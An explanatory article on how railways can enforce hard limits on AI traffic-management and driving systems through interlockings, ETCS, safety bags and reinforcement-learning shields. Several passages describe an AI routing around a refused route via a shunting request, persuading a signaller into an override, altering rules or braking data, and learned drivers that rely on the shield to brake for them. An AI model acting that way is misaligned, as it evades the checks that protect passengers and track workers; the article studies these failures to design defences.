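A train is standing on track 1 at the example station, and another is approaching from the west. An AI traffic management system requests route A1, from signal A into track 1. Its confidence is 99.99%, perhaps because it predicts that the standing train will leave in time. The interlocking keeps signal A at stop because track 1 is occupied.

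### A request for the occupied track

The AI's request names only the start and end of a route, such as "from signal A to track 1". *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996) describes how a British signaller requests a route by pressing a button at the entrance signal and then one at the exit signal. According to Open Rail Data Wiki's *Route setting*, automatic route-setting software at places such as London Liverpool Street mimics the signaller's actions.

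The interlocking finds the row for that route in its control table and compares that row with the state of the equipment. The right-hand column shows the same checks for track 2.

| What the interlocking reads | Request for A1 | Request for A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points P1 | Free to move | Free to move |
| Conflicting routes | None set | None set |
| Section J1, over the points | Clear | Clear |
| Station track | T1 occupied | T2 clear |
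| Result | Signal A stays at stop | Signal A clears |

The model's 99.99% confidence has no effect because no condition in the control table refers to confidence. The request message may also have no room for a confidence figure. In the British computer interlockings that Morley studied, a request for a route that crosses from one interlocking to another travels as a code in an eight-bit message. The second interlocking treats it exactly like a request from its own signaller's panel.

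These interlockings, called Solid State Interlocking, discard a request for an unavailable route without replying, so the sender can tell only because the route does not light up on the display. Other signalling equipment does report a refusal. *Interface specification SCI-TDS* (2023), published by EULYNX, a group of European infrastructure managers, includes "Command Rejected" among the messages between an interlocking and train detection. A traffic management system needs a similar reply, preferably with a reason such as "T1 occupied", so that the AI can plan again.

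Software usually resends a message when it gets no reply, because the message may have been lost. Solid State Interlocking limits the harm from repeated requests by working in slots of at least 9.5 milliseconds and processing at most one waiting request per slot, only if time remains after the slot's safety work. A flood of requests therefore cannot displace the safety calculations, but it could delay a signaller's command to cancel a route, which waits in the same queue. A railway should limit the number of requests from an AI before they enter that queue.

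Interlockings differ in when they check for a train. In Morley's example rule, the program tests the points and the opposing routes before it locks a route, but checks track occupation only before it clears the signal. Under such a rule, the request for A1 would move P1 and lock it towards track 1, and signal A would clear automatically once the standing train had left.

This helps signallers, who can set a route before the previous train is out of the way. But if the approaching train overran signal A in the meantime, points P1 would direct it into the occupied track instead of the empty one. Checking occupation before moving the points is safer for a model that may send many premature requests.

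A model that is refused route A1 might get around the refusal by requesting the shunting version, because interlockings allow shunting movements into occupied tracks. The Open Rail Data Wiki lists shunting, and moves into platforms that may already hold a train, as the main cases in which British automatic route setting still needs the signaller. An AI should also need the signaller for these moves.

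### A request for the empty track

The AI now requests route A2, and the interlocking carries out five steps:

1. It checks that P1 can move to track 2, that J1 and T2 are clear, and that no conflicting route is set.
2. It locks the whole route in a single action, so that no conflicting request can take part of it.
3. It moves P1 and waits until contacts in the points confirm their position.
4. It checks that the lamp in signal A is drawing current and that the signals for conflicting routes are at stop.
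5. It clears signal A.

The checks continue after the signal clears. Solid State Interlocking exchanges messages with every set of points and every signal about every 0.6 to 1 second, and each time it recalculates what the signal should show. If a wagon rolled onto track 2, signal A would return to stop at about the next exchange. If the messages stopped arriving, the trackside equipment would turn the signal to red by itself.

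### What makes the interlocking independent

The interlocking protects against the model's mistakes only if the model cannot influence the checks. This independence has five parts.

The first way to enforce these limits is to use separate hardware. In Morley's account, automatic route setting computers are outside Solid State Interlocking and connect to it through panel processors that have no safety role. Three other processors make the safety decisions. A crash or an overload in the AI's computer therefore does not affect those decisions.

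Newer designs rely less on special hardware. *Interlocking in the Cloud* (Steffens, 2024) describes a Siemens pilot in Austria that runs an interlocking on the same type of commercial computer as the command systems. Machines of the same type can share a processor flaw. Steffens and Valvoda also say the platform must be able to run applications of different safety grades on the same hardware. If a railway ran its AI on the interlocking's own machines, the interlocking's independence from the AI would depend on the software that separates them.

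The interlocking must use track circuits or axle counters to detect that track 1 is occupied. If the AI supplied that information from a camera, a single misread image could lead to both the request and its approval.

A narrow message format limits the commands the model can send. In the EULYNX (2024) reference architecture, automatic route setting interacts with the interlocking only by sending it commands and processing the statuses that come back. A short list of commands is also easier to test than free text or a general programming interface.

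The AI must also be unable to change the rules. Solid State Interlocking stores its program and station data in memory chips that it can read but not overwrite while running. EULYNX provides a separate interface for updating software and configuration data, and requires protection against unauthorised access to safety-critical software. An AI that sets routes needs no account on that interface. If it had an account, it could delete the condition that T1 must be clear and then send a request that passes every remaining check.

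Finally, different people should develop the model and the interlocking. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling, defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". The definition concerns people and organisations, but the word "intellectual" raises the question of whether two copies of a language model are independent. If one copy drafts the interlocking's rules and the other plans the traffic, a misunderstanding about when a track counts as clear may affect both the request and the check.

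Europe's next generation of signalling separates planning from protection. EU Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), which is still under review, lists a Plan Execution System and a European Trackside Protection System as separate subsystems. According to EU Rail's *Task 2 Traffic CS* (2025), the protection system will combine the interlocking with the control centre that issues ETCS movement authorities by radio.

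Early drafts from RCA, a European initiative to define a common signalling architecture, show how this division can work. In RCA's *APS SL specification* (2019), a rule-based safety system grants or rejects each request from the planning side. RCA's *TMS PE specification* (2019) moves some traditional interlocking work to the planning side, including arranging flank protection. This means setting nearby points or signals so that a vehicle on a neighbouring track cannot run into the side of a train. The safety system still applies the rules, but its program can be smaller and easier to prove, while learned software could take over more of the planning.

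### Three computers that vote

An interlocking can also fail, so Solid State Interlocking uses three identical processors that run the same software and compare their outputs, an arrangement called two-out-of-three voting. If one processor would clear signal A and the other two would hold it at stop, the signal stays at stop and the system disconnects the processor that disagreed. The remaining two continue for as long as they agree. If the system had started with only two processors, any disagreement would force it to stop, because there would be no way to tell which one was wrong.

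Suppose each processor has a probability p of producing a wrong output in a given hour, and that a design fault common to all three has a probability q of taking effect. The chance of a wrong majority is at most about:

P(wrong) ≈ 3p² + q

The factor of 3 comes from the three possible pairs of processors. If p is 10⁻⁵ and there is no common fault, the result is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A common fault with a q of only 10⁻⁷ makes the result more than 300 times larger. Adding processors would not help, since all of them would run the same faulty program and give the same wrong answer.

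Morley built a mathematical model of the procedure that two neighbouring Solid State Interlockings use to set a route across their boundary, and found "moderately serious design flaws" of this kind. Voting among identical processors does not protect against such flaws. Morley also proved that a simple change would remove them with negligible loss of performance.

The newer Siemens platform also runs the same interlocking logic in several parallel instances. For the Austrian pilot, Siemens kept the approved logic and data unchanged. Past checks and experience therefore still apply, but any undiscovered design fault remains.

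One remedy is to have several teams write the program separately. IEC (2000), the international body for electrotechnical standards, describes this technique in a since-replaced edition of its general safety standard, but warns that separate programs do not remove all design faults or prevent misreadings of the specification. The teams can also all reproduce an error in the specification, because they all work from it. If the control table omits route B2 from the conflicts of A2, three separately written programs can all let two trains enter track 2 from opposite ends.

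### The safety bag and ELEKTRA

A safety bag can catch this kind of error because engineers build it to a different specification. IEC defines it as an external monitor, running on an independent computer, that keeps the main computer's actions "safe, not necessarily correct". It continuously monitors the main computer and prevents it from entering an unsafe state. The safety bag's hardware and software need the appropriate SIL.

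At the example station, the main program might follow the faulty control table. The safety bag might have only a general rule, such as "no two routes from opposite ends may lead into the same section", which it could apply without a timetable or a list of conflicts. If the main program issued a command to clear signal A for track 2 while signal B was clear for the same track, the safety bag would block the command.

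An ordinary interlocking already enforces limits on signals, points and routes for an AI traffic management system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes the same idea among its general measures, as a supervision function that constrains a system to safe limits. A safety bag inside the interlocking also checks the interlocking's own decisions.

The best-known railway example is ELEKTRA, an Austrian electronic interlocking whose checker is reported to have been an expert system, which applies rules written by people and does not learn from data. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a module that would guarantee the system's safety. They were building a complete prototype for ELEKTRA in OPS83, an AI programming language, with about 100 to 200 safety rules.

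*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes the system in service. Alcatel Austria began developing it in 1985 and put the first installation into operation in 1989. About 15 were running by 1995. The system had two channels of different design to guard against design faults, and triplicated hardware to guard against breakdowns. This design is consistent with the reports of a rule-based checker in the second channel, but a prototype from 1987 does not prove that the same software entered service.

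The field record was encouraging but too short to prove much about safety, so the safety case had to rest on the design. Even if all 15 installations had run since the start of 1989, they would have accumulated only about 850,000 hours by the middle of 1995. Proving SIL 4 through operation alone would take 300 million failure-free hours, according to Braband and Schäbe.

Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reported Alcatel's delivery of an ELEKTRA interlocking with 188 sets of points at Wels, which the company called the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer later described a Thales Austria signalling platform, launched in 2001 and used in more than twenty countries. They planned more support for diverse hardware and software in its next generation.

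ELEKTRA is a poor precedent for giving learned models a safety role. A signalling engineer could read each of its rules and compare it with a signalling principle, which nobody can do with the parameters of a neural network. Moreover, ELEKTRA used AI technology as the checker, whereas a modern railway is trying to have something simpler check the AI.

A second specification can also block legitimate movements. The general rule about opposite ends, for example, would block a legitimate shunting movement unless somebody had written an exception for it. Staff have to work around each false refusal caused by a missing exception.

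### Keeping override commands out of reach

All these checks apply to ordinary route requests. An override command, such as a substitute signal, skips some or all of them, so the railway has to prevent the AI from sending one.

This is difficult because ordinary commands and overrides can share a connection. In the EULYNX architecture, the signaller's workstation and automatic route setting both belong to the traffic control system and use the same type of interface to the interlocking. A fixed list of messages does not solve the problem if the list includes an override. For example, the messages EULYNX specifies between the interlocking and train detection include a command to force a section's status to clear. Misusing that command has the same effect as wrongly resetting an axle counter.

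The railway can put a filter between the AI and the interlocking that forwards only listed commands. At the example station, the list could contain requests for the four arrival routes and the corresponding departure routes, and commands to return a signal to stop. The filter would drop everything else, including commands that an engineer adds to the interlocking later. A list of forbidden commands would be weaker, because somebody would have to remember to extend it when new commands are added.

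The AI also needs its own identity and permissions. If it logs in as a signaller, the interlocking cannot distinguish its commands from a person's. The same problem arises if an AI agent operates the signaller's screen by moving the pointer and clicking, because it can use every button the signaller can.

A separate terminal provides a physical barrier. Solid State Interlocking has a technician's console for barring routes and locking points during maintenance, and signallers do not directly control the restrictions entered there. Overrides could have a similar terminal with no data connection to the AI. IEC also recommends key switches that limit the available commands to a special operating mode. A person would have to turn the key, which software cannot do.

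The RCA draft lets the planning system ask the safety system to lift a usage restriction on an area of track. That may be reasonable when the safety system can check the reason for the restriction, but the AI should not be able to send such a request for a restriction that protects track workers.

### When staff approve whatever the AI proposes

Even with these barriers in place, the AI can still cause an override by persuading a person to issue it. Suppose signal A will not clear, and the AI displays a message on the signaller's screen recommending a substitute signal with 99.99% confidence. The signaller walks to the separate terminal, turns the key and lights the signal. Every technical barrier has worked as designed, and the command came from an authorised person. If a train is standing on the track ahead, a collision may result.

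Ordinary confirmation screens help little when the AI has prepared the command. IEC recommends repeating an input back to operators before it takes effect, so that they can notice a mistake. That works when an operator meant to press "track 2" and sees "track 1", but an operator who didn't choose the command has no earlier intention to compare it with. IEC also warns that repeated presses of "enter" or "yes" must not lead to an unsafe action, but here a single press is enough to cause one.

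A better procedure makes the signaller gather evidence before seeing the recommendation, for example by requiring them to enter where the last train is and how they know. A program could then compare the answer with train detection and the interlocking's record of routes, and withhold the recommendation if the three don't match. The extra time is acceptable for a command that signallers seldom need.

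A second person adds protection only if that person has separate information. Two people who approve the same AI recommendation from the same screen could fail together, as the two signallers did before the near miss at Bruchköbel.

Simulator sessions with planted dangerous suggestions can reveal over-reliance, but they need many suggestions. If a signaller's rejection rate is r, the chance of rejecting all of n planted suggestions is rⁿ. A signaller who rejects all 29 of 29 has shown, with 95% statistical confidence, a rate above 90%. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299 rejections without a miss. At one planted suggestion per training day, a railway can't test each signaller on nearly that many. People may also be more alert in a simulator than at the end of a quiet night shift.

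Assessors should therefore be cautious about counting a signaller's approval as a strong barrier. In normal working they don't need to rely on it, because the interlocking still checks the route. If a dispatcher and a signaller both approve a bad suggestion from DB InfraGO's assistant without thinking, the likely result is a delayed train.

The company plans to replace telephone calls with digital messages, which could lead signallers to approve more requests without thinking, since a call gives them a chance to ask why. This risk is tolerable as long as the messages lead only to ordinary route requests. If the assistant began to recommend overrides, the signaller's approval would be the last check unless the railway also enforced the hard limit on recommending them.

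## How are limits on a train's speed enforced when AI is driving?

The interlocking can hold signal A at stop, but it cannot slow an approaching train. If a learned model is driving that train, automatic train protection has to make it stop in time. The on-board part of ETCS does this by comparing, several times a second, the distance the train needs to stop with the distance it has left.

### How ETCS supervises a train

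Besides the movement authority, ETCS needs a speed profile, which gives the highest permitted speed at each place up to the end of that authority. Where several limits cover the same place, such as the normal line speed and a temporary restriction for a damaged bridge, the lowest applies.

Working backwards from the end of the authority, the on-board computer calculates how fast the train can be going at each point and still stop in time with its emergency brake. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the EU railway agency, calls the result the emergency brake deceleration curve. The computer calculates a similar curve for every place where the speed limit drops. Brakes take a few seconds to build up force, so ETCS has to act before the train reaches the curve. It does so through a series of earlier limits:

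| Limit, in the order the train reaches them | With a human driver | With automatic train operation |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display tells the driver to prepare to brake | No effect |
| Permitted speed | The driver should be braking by now | No effect |
| Warning | A warning sounds | No effect |
| Service brake intervention (optional) | ETCS applies the normal brake in full | The same |
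| Emergency brake intervention | ETCS applies the emergency brake | The same |

The right-hand column follows Vogel (2026), in *Modellierung von Guidance Curves für den Digitalen Knoten Stuttgart*, an article on the ETCS project around Stuttgart. Driving software may run the train right up to the intervention limits, and the equipment suppresses the warnings meant for people. In ERA's passenger train examples, a driver has 9 seconds between the indication and the permitted speed limit, and another 4 seconds before ETCS intervenes. At 160 km/h, the train covers 578 m in those 13 seconds. Software can use only part of that distance, because it needs some reserve for corrections and normally stops the train with the service brake, which is often weaker than the emergency brake.

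ERA's *SUBSET-023* (2023), the ETCS glossary, defines an automatic driving mode in which software operates the traction and brakes while ETCS still fully protects against overspeed and overrun. ERA's operational requirements for automatic train operation (2024) therefore treat the driving software as not safety-critical and assign any safety requirements to ETCS or other safety systems. This division does not work for functions such as opening the doors, as Europe's Rail found, but it works well for speed because ETCS itself measures the speed and controls a brake that the driving software cannot release.

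### Overruling a request for more power

A simplified formula shows how the supervision works:

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take full effect, and a is the deceleration. Suppose the train approaching signal A is travelling at 160 km/h, or 44.4 m/s, with a delay of 5 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s². It covers 222 m during the delay and 1,411 m while braking, so it needs 1,633 m to stop.

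If its authority ends at signal A, 1,000 m ahead, 160 km/h is far too fast. Setting the stopping distance to d = 1,000 m and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √((at)² + 2ad) = −3.5 + √(12.25 + 1,400) ≈ 34.1 m/s, or about 123 km/h

Suppose the train is travelling at 123 km/h at this point and the model commands more power, having predicted with 99.99% confidence that signal A is about to clear. ETCS still cuts the power and applies the brake, because its calculation uses only speed, distance and braking data. If the prediction is correct, the interlocking will clear the route and the train will receive a longer authority, which raises the permitted speed without relying on the model's prediction.

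An AI that drives a train should have no access to the train's braking data entries. On trains whose make-up varies, staff enter a figure for braking power, and ETCS converts it into a deceleration. If the AI could enter a figure that raised the deceleration from 0.7 to 0.8 m/s², the highest speed 1,000 m before signal A would rise from 123 to 130 km/h.

### What the simple formula leaves out

In practice, a train's braking rate varies, and the track can be sloped or wet. The table shows how much the stopping distance from 160 km/h grows when we change one assumption at a time.

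| Condition | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 1,633 m |
| True speed 2.98% above the measured speed | 1,725 m |
| Downhill slope of 1% | 1,863 m |
| Slippery rail that limits braking to 0.5 m/s² | 2,198 m |

According to ERA, ETCS calculates how hard a train can brake in an emergency by multiplying its nominal emergency deceleration by one factor for variation between brakes on dry rails and another for wet rails. It then adds or subtracts the effect of the slope. For example, a nominal 1.25 m/s² with factors of 0.72 and 0.87 becomes 0.78 m/s², and a 1% downhill slope reduces it to about 0.68 m/s². ERA's braking-curve calculator also takes account of areas of reduced adhesion and areas where a type of brake may not be used (ERA, 2024).

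For one three-coach train at 160 km/h, the distance from the indication to the stopping point is 2,107 m when ETCS has detailed data on the train's brakes. When ETCS has only the general braking figure that staff enter for trains of varying make-up, the distance is 357 m longer, at 2,464 m, solely because the data is less detailed.

The infrastructure manager decides how reliably trains must achieve the deceleration assumed for dry rails. In the example with detailed brake data, no more than one emergency braking in 100 million may fall short of it. ERA warns against confusing this limit with the tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the on-board equipment, which covers failures to command the brakes when needed. Even if ETCS commands the brakes correctly, the train can overrun if the rails are more slippery than the margins allow.

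Enforcement also has a gap close to the stopping point. According to Vogel, most stopping points around Stuttgart have a release speed of 15 km/h, below which ETCS does not supervise the braking curve. Without a release speed, errors in the measured position could halt trains too early. ETCS still brakes a train that passes the end of its authority, but by the simple formula a train travelling at 15 km/h needs 33 m to stop, so the track beyond the stopping point has to provide that distance.

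### Replacing an action

On a moving train, the enforcing layer has to replace the model's unsafe action with a safe one. If ETCS only ignored a request for more power, the train would still coast towards signal A. An interlocking can safely ignore a bad route request because nothing moves when it does.

The Simplex architecture is a general design for enforcing such limits. A complex controller, such as a learned model, runs the system most of the time. A switch transfers control to a much simpler fallback controller, which engineers can verify, before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. An AI driver under ETCS fits this pattern, with the emergency brake as the fallback.

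The switch must take account of speed as well as position. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. Similarly, 1,000 m before signal A, a train at 100 km/h can still stop in time but one at 140 km/h cannot. The paper's method computes enforcing layers that can also limit acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Such limits lengthen braking distance. If a comfort rule holds a train's braking to 0.7 m/s² when its brakes could deliver 1.2, the train needs 1,411 m to stop from 160 km/h instead of 823 m. Comfort should therefore remain a preference that the emergency brake can override.

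### A braking controller with a proof

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start from a train controller that has only two actions, accelerating at rate A or braking at rate B. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if the train could do so for a whole control cycle of T seconds and still stop before the end of its authority:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

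Here x is the train's position and e is the end of the authority. The first terms give the train's position at the end of the cycle, and the last term is the braking distance from its new, higher speed.

Suppose T is the 5-second delay in the earlier example, A is 0.5 m/s² and B is 0.7 m/s². At 123 km/h the train would need 1,132 m but has only 1,000 m left, so the controller does not allow it to accelerate. The controller allows acceleration only up to about 114 km/h. Between 114 and 123 km/h, the train can still stop in time but may not accelerate.

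The proof is by induction, like the proofs for interlockings, but it also covers continuous motion. If the train can stop in time at the start, it can still stop in time after any permitted action followed by up to T seconds of movement. The controller doesn't specify which permitted action to take, so a learned model can choose one to save time or energy. If the model chooses an action that fails the test, the system brakes.

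A fixed controller has to assume the worst slope that might be ahead. Feng and colleagues therefore added a version that estimates the slope from noisy measurements during the run and relaxes the limit as the estimate improves. They used reinforcement learning to train models to drive simulated trains, with and without these supervisors. In the table, a crash means reaching an unsafe state, such as overrunning the stopping point. The return is the reward the model receives, mainly for arriving quickly.

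| Task | Supervisor | Return in testing | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trips over one hill | None | 8.3 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| | Fixed | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular tracks, precise sensors | None | 10.0 | 102.7 | 0 |
| | Fixed | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoother tracks, noisy sensors | None | 9.5 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
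| | Fixed | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are averages over repeated runs. The fixed supervisor reduced the model's return by between a third and two fifths, and the adaptive one recovered much of that loss. Testing lasted only 10,000 steps, so the proof is much better evidence of safety than the zeros in the table. On the irregular tracks, even the unsupervised model didn't crash in testing, though it had crashed about 100 times in training.

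The adaptive version has a weaker guarantee, because a run of misleading measurements can make the slope look gentler than it is. For the varied tracks, the researchers allowed at most a 10⁻⁷ probability of this per episode. If an episode is one approach to a station and a train makes 20 approaches an hour, the permitted risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is in the SIL 1 band, far short of the SIL 4 expected of train protection.

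### Shields as masks and as corrections

The supervisors in these experiments are shields, enforcement layers that engineers compute from a model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced shields for learning agents, points out that a shield does not depend on how the agent works inside. A shield's main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

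*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to apply a shield. A pre-shield restricts the available actions before the agent chooses. At 120 km/h, 1,000 m before signal A, the agent could choose only "coast" or "brake". A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and then corrects the choice, for example by changing a request for power into a command to brake before it reaches the motors.

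A mask works only if the agent's software accepts it, whereas a correction works with any agent because it sits between the agent and the train. A railway that uses a mask to make training more efficient should therefore still install a correction on the train, in case a software fault makes the agent ignore the mask.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, connects shield computation to the standard Python software for reinforcement learning, which removes much of the programming work. They demonstrate it in small grid worlds. For a railway, the hard part would still be building an accurate model of the train, its brakes and the line.

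### When a shield accepts a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to an unsafe state. It guarantees safety if its model is right, and only this kind of shield can enforce a hard limit.

Suppose the model includes a one in 100 million chance that the brakes fall short. Every departure then carries some risk, so the rule, taken literally, would make the shield block every train from leaving. ETCS avoids this by fixing a guaranteed deceleration in advance and treating it as certain. There is still a small risk that the brakes will fall short of that figure, but the driving software cannot choose to increase it.

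Probabilistic shields let the agent take a small risk with each action. TempestPy, for example, permits an action if its estimated risk is below a threshold that the user sets. When no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. Even small risks add up over many actions. If a driving model makes one decision a second and each is allowed a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, the total could reach about one accident in 280 hours.

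The shield also needs to calculate risk over a long enough period. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code looks 15 steps ahead and accepts a risk of 5%. With one-second steps, the shield would accept a train travelling at 160 km/h 1,000 m before signal A, because the train would still be short of the signal 15 seconds later. But the train would need 1,633 m to stop, so the collision would already be unavoidable.

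*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of probabilistic shield does not guarantee any overall level of safety. It also proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a set limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it. Suppose the permitted risk is one half, and each journey passes through one of two junctions with equal probability. An agent that always crashes at one junction and never at the other just meets the limit, while an agent that always crashes at both exceeds it. A shield observes only the junction the train has reached, so it cannot tell these agents apart. It must either interfere with some acceptable agents or allow some unacceptable ones.

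One of their remedies tracks the risk along the way, so that an agent that has taken enough safe actions may later take an unsafe one. In their experiments this shield ended up allowing the same actions as a classical one, but the principle does not suit a railway, because a careful run from the last station does not justify letting a train approach signal A too fast.

Any of these guarantees can fail if the shield's model is wrong. Suppose engineers test a brake 1,000 times on wet rails without a failure. A shield built on the observed failure rate would assume that the brake never fails, although the 3/n rule shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields built on single estimates can violate their safety limits. Its robust shield assumes the worst value in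 a range that very probably contains the true one. As more data narrows the range, the shield becomes less restrictive. It still cannot allow for something missing from the model, such as oil on the rails.

The written limit can also be wrong. Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy*, gives an example rule for a metro shield: the train's speed must always stay above 1 km/h and below 119 km/h. The rule is reasonable for a simulated run between stations, but on a real train it would prevent the driving software from stopping in an emergency.

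### Does a learned driver lean on its shield?

Zhao's experiments simulated 16 runs between stations on line 17 of the Chengdu metro. The AI agent received the train's position, speed and running time, and set the traction or braking. Its reward depended on energy, punctuality and comfort. A shield checked whether each command would take the train over the speed limit. If it would, a search through possible next steps chose a replacement.

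Zhao tested two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, and neither exceeded the speed limit with the shield in place. With each algorithm, the average time was longer than planned on 15 of the 16 runs, and five of the 32 averages differed from the plan by more than the permitted 30 seconds. The SAC version took about 10% longer overall. Zhao reports an energy saving, but the simulated figures include energy recovered in braking and the real-world figures do not. The trains also ran more slowly, which saves energy by itself.

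Zhao found that agents trained behind an ordinary shield still needed it to correct them between 18 and 136 times per run after training. The shield had replaced their unsafe commands during training, so they had little reason to learn to stop issuing them.

In another test, Zhao replaced the agent with a constant demand for full power and counted the shield's corrections on 14 of the runs. On 10 of them, the DDPG agent trained behind an ordinary shield had needed nearly as many corrections, with a difference of less than 10%. On one run, both needed 35. These similar counts suggest that the agent had learned to demand power and leave the braking to the shield, though they don't prove that the two drove in the same way.

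An agent that relies on the shield to correct its speed looks safe while the shield works. If the shield fails, the train will probably exceed the limit on its next run, whereas an agent that rarely needs correcting might run for a long time without harm. Relying on the shield therefore removes much of the benefit of having two layers of protection.

To reduce the corrections, Zhao trained a second network to copy the corrected commands from the best runs. With SAC, this cut the corrections to an average of at most 0.34 per run. The results with DDPG were less consistent, and one run still needed 18.6 corrections, down from 18.8.

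An agent that needs few corrections can still drive poorly. When Zhao tested a trained SAC agent on sections of the line it had not been trained on, it needed no corrections but took 499 seconds to complete a run planned for 259.

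## What can be enforced when the AI is itself the sensor?

ETCS can overrule a learned driver because it gets the train's speed, position and the end of its movement authority from other equipment. Suppose a person is standing on track 2 at the example station. Train detection registers only rail vehicles, so the interlocking clears signal A and ETCS lets the train run towards the person. If no human driver is looking ahead, a learned model with a camera may be the only equipment that can detect whether the track is free.

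An engineer could write the missing rule in the interlocking's notation:

G ( moving → ¬obstructed )

The rule should constrain the model's output, but it depends on that output for the value of "obstructed". If the model misses a person, the value is false, and the train hits the person without breaking any limit.

Lineside signals raise a similar problem. Bocault (2024) contrasts automatic metros, which need special equipment on both the train and the track, with autonomous trains for existing lines, which may have to read lineside signals with machine learning. Signals are an easier case than people on the track, whom nobody keeps a record of, because the interlocking already records what each signal shows and a railway can send that record to the train.

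### Removing the need to look

Driverless metros avoid most of the problem by keeping people off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors. This is expensive on a long regional line, where fences would still leave level crossings open and would not stop a falling tree.

ETCS Level 2 removes the need to read signals, because the train receives its authority to move by radio. It also narrows the detector's task. In AutomatedTrain, a German project on driverless trips to and from depots, engineers could leave collisions with other trains out of object detection because ETCS fully supervises the movement, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the country's rail digitalisation programme. However, every track the train will use must be equipped with ETCS, including those in the depots.

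A sensor fixed beside the track protects only the place where it is installed, but detection is easier than from a train because the sensor's view hardly changes. CLEARSY (2026), the company behind the main B tool, has designed a radar that compares a section of track with a reference image and signals to approaching trains whether the section is free or occupied. The Czech signalling company AŽD Praha has connected a 3D detector at a level crossing to ETCS. Kampík's *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* gives its detection time as under 0.6 seconds, after which ETCS automatically limits trains to 10 km/h before the crossing.

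### Braking only, at a speed that suits the sensors

False alarms aside, a model that can only add restrictions cannot make a train less safe. This guarantee is useful when a driver is also watching, but on a driverless train it means only that the train is no less safe than one with nobody watching.

Between June and September 2025, the Dutch railway company NS and the train builder CAF tested such a design on a converted passenger train, running without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede and in the adjoining yards. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned detector passed objects to a conventional program. The program treated anything on the track, or within 0.5 m of it, as a new end of authority, and slowed the train for anything within 1.5 m. It used either that end of authority or the one from the signals, whichever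 was nearer, so a detection could shorten the authority but never extend it beyond the signals. If the detector reported a fault, the train braked and remained stopped until the fault had cleared.

Fixed zones are a crude measure of danger. In the Dutch trial, people standing safely behind the platform line set off false alarms, as did trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. *Beyond object identification* (2024) points out that a system also has to decide whether an object poses a risk, and treats this as a separate problem from recognising it.

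The Dutch design allowed the model to release a restriction it had caused. The program lifted each restriction some time after the obstacle disappeared from the data. If the camera loses sight of a person who is still on the track, the train may start moving towards them. A stricter rule would hold the train until a remote operator had looked at the video and approved the restart. The trial had a remote operator in Utrecht who could stop and drive the train, so the rule is feasible, but every false alarm would delay the train by several minutes and take some of the operator's attention.

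Braking also helps only if there is room for it. Braakman and colleagues calculated how far the train travels after the camera captures an obstacle, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 1.1 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 40 km/h | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |

In tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera consistently detected a person at up to 50 m and a train or buffer stop at up to 70 m. A second set of sensors, including a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), extended these ranges to 70 m and 90 m. The team used only the stereo camera on the moving train, so the train could stop for a person only at speeds up to 34 km/h. It ran at up to 80 km/h on parts of the route, with a safety driver on board.

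Even 34 km/h leaves no margin. Stopping 15 m short of the person, the trial's own safety distance, lowers the limit to about 28 km/h. If the train also brakes at only the 0.7 m/s² used in the earlier examples, the limit falls to about 23 km/h.

Other systems detect objects from further away. Railway PRO reports that a shunting locomotive with radar and cameras detected obstacles at up to 500 m, which would be enough to stop from about 115 km/h on the Dutch assumptions. *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a CORDIS summary of the European SMART2 project, reports that one sensor system on the train and two along the track together had a range of more than 2 km on a Serbian test line. These maximum ranges don't measure how often the systems miss an obstacle. ETCS can enforce a speed cap without the model, but the cap only ensures that the train has room to stop after the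 model detects an obstacle, not that it will detect one.

### Tested conditions and different sensors

The 50 m range applies in daylight and good visibility. A railway therefore has to keep the train within its operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers have evidence. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* describes a tool in which engineers write the boundaries of this domain as true-or-false statements that a program can read. A clock, a map and a visibility meter are enough to enforce "no driverless running after sunset, off the approved route or in fog". Outside this domain, trains need drivers or have to stop. This would happen often for the Dutch train, since all its runs took place in summer daylight and mostly in dry weather.

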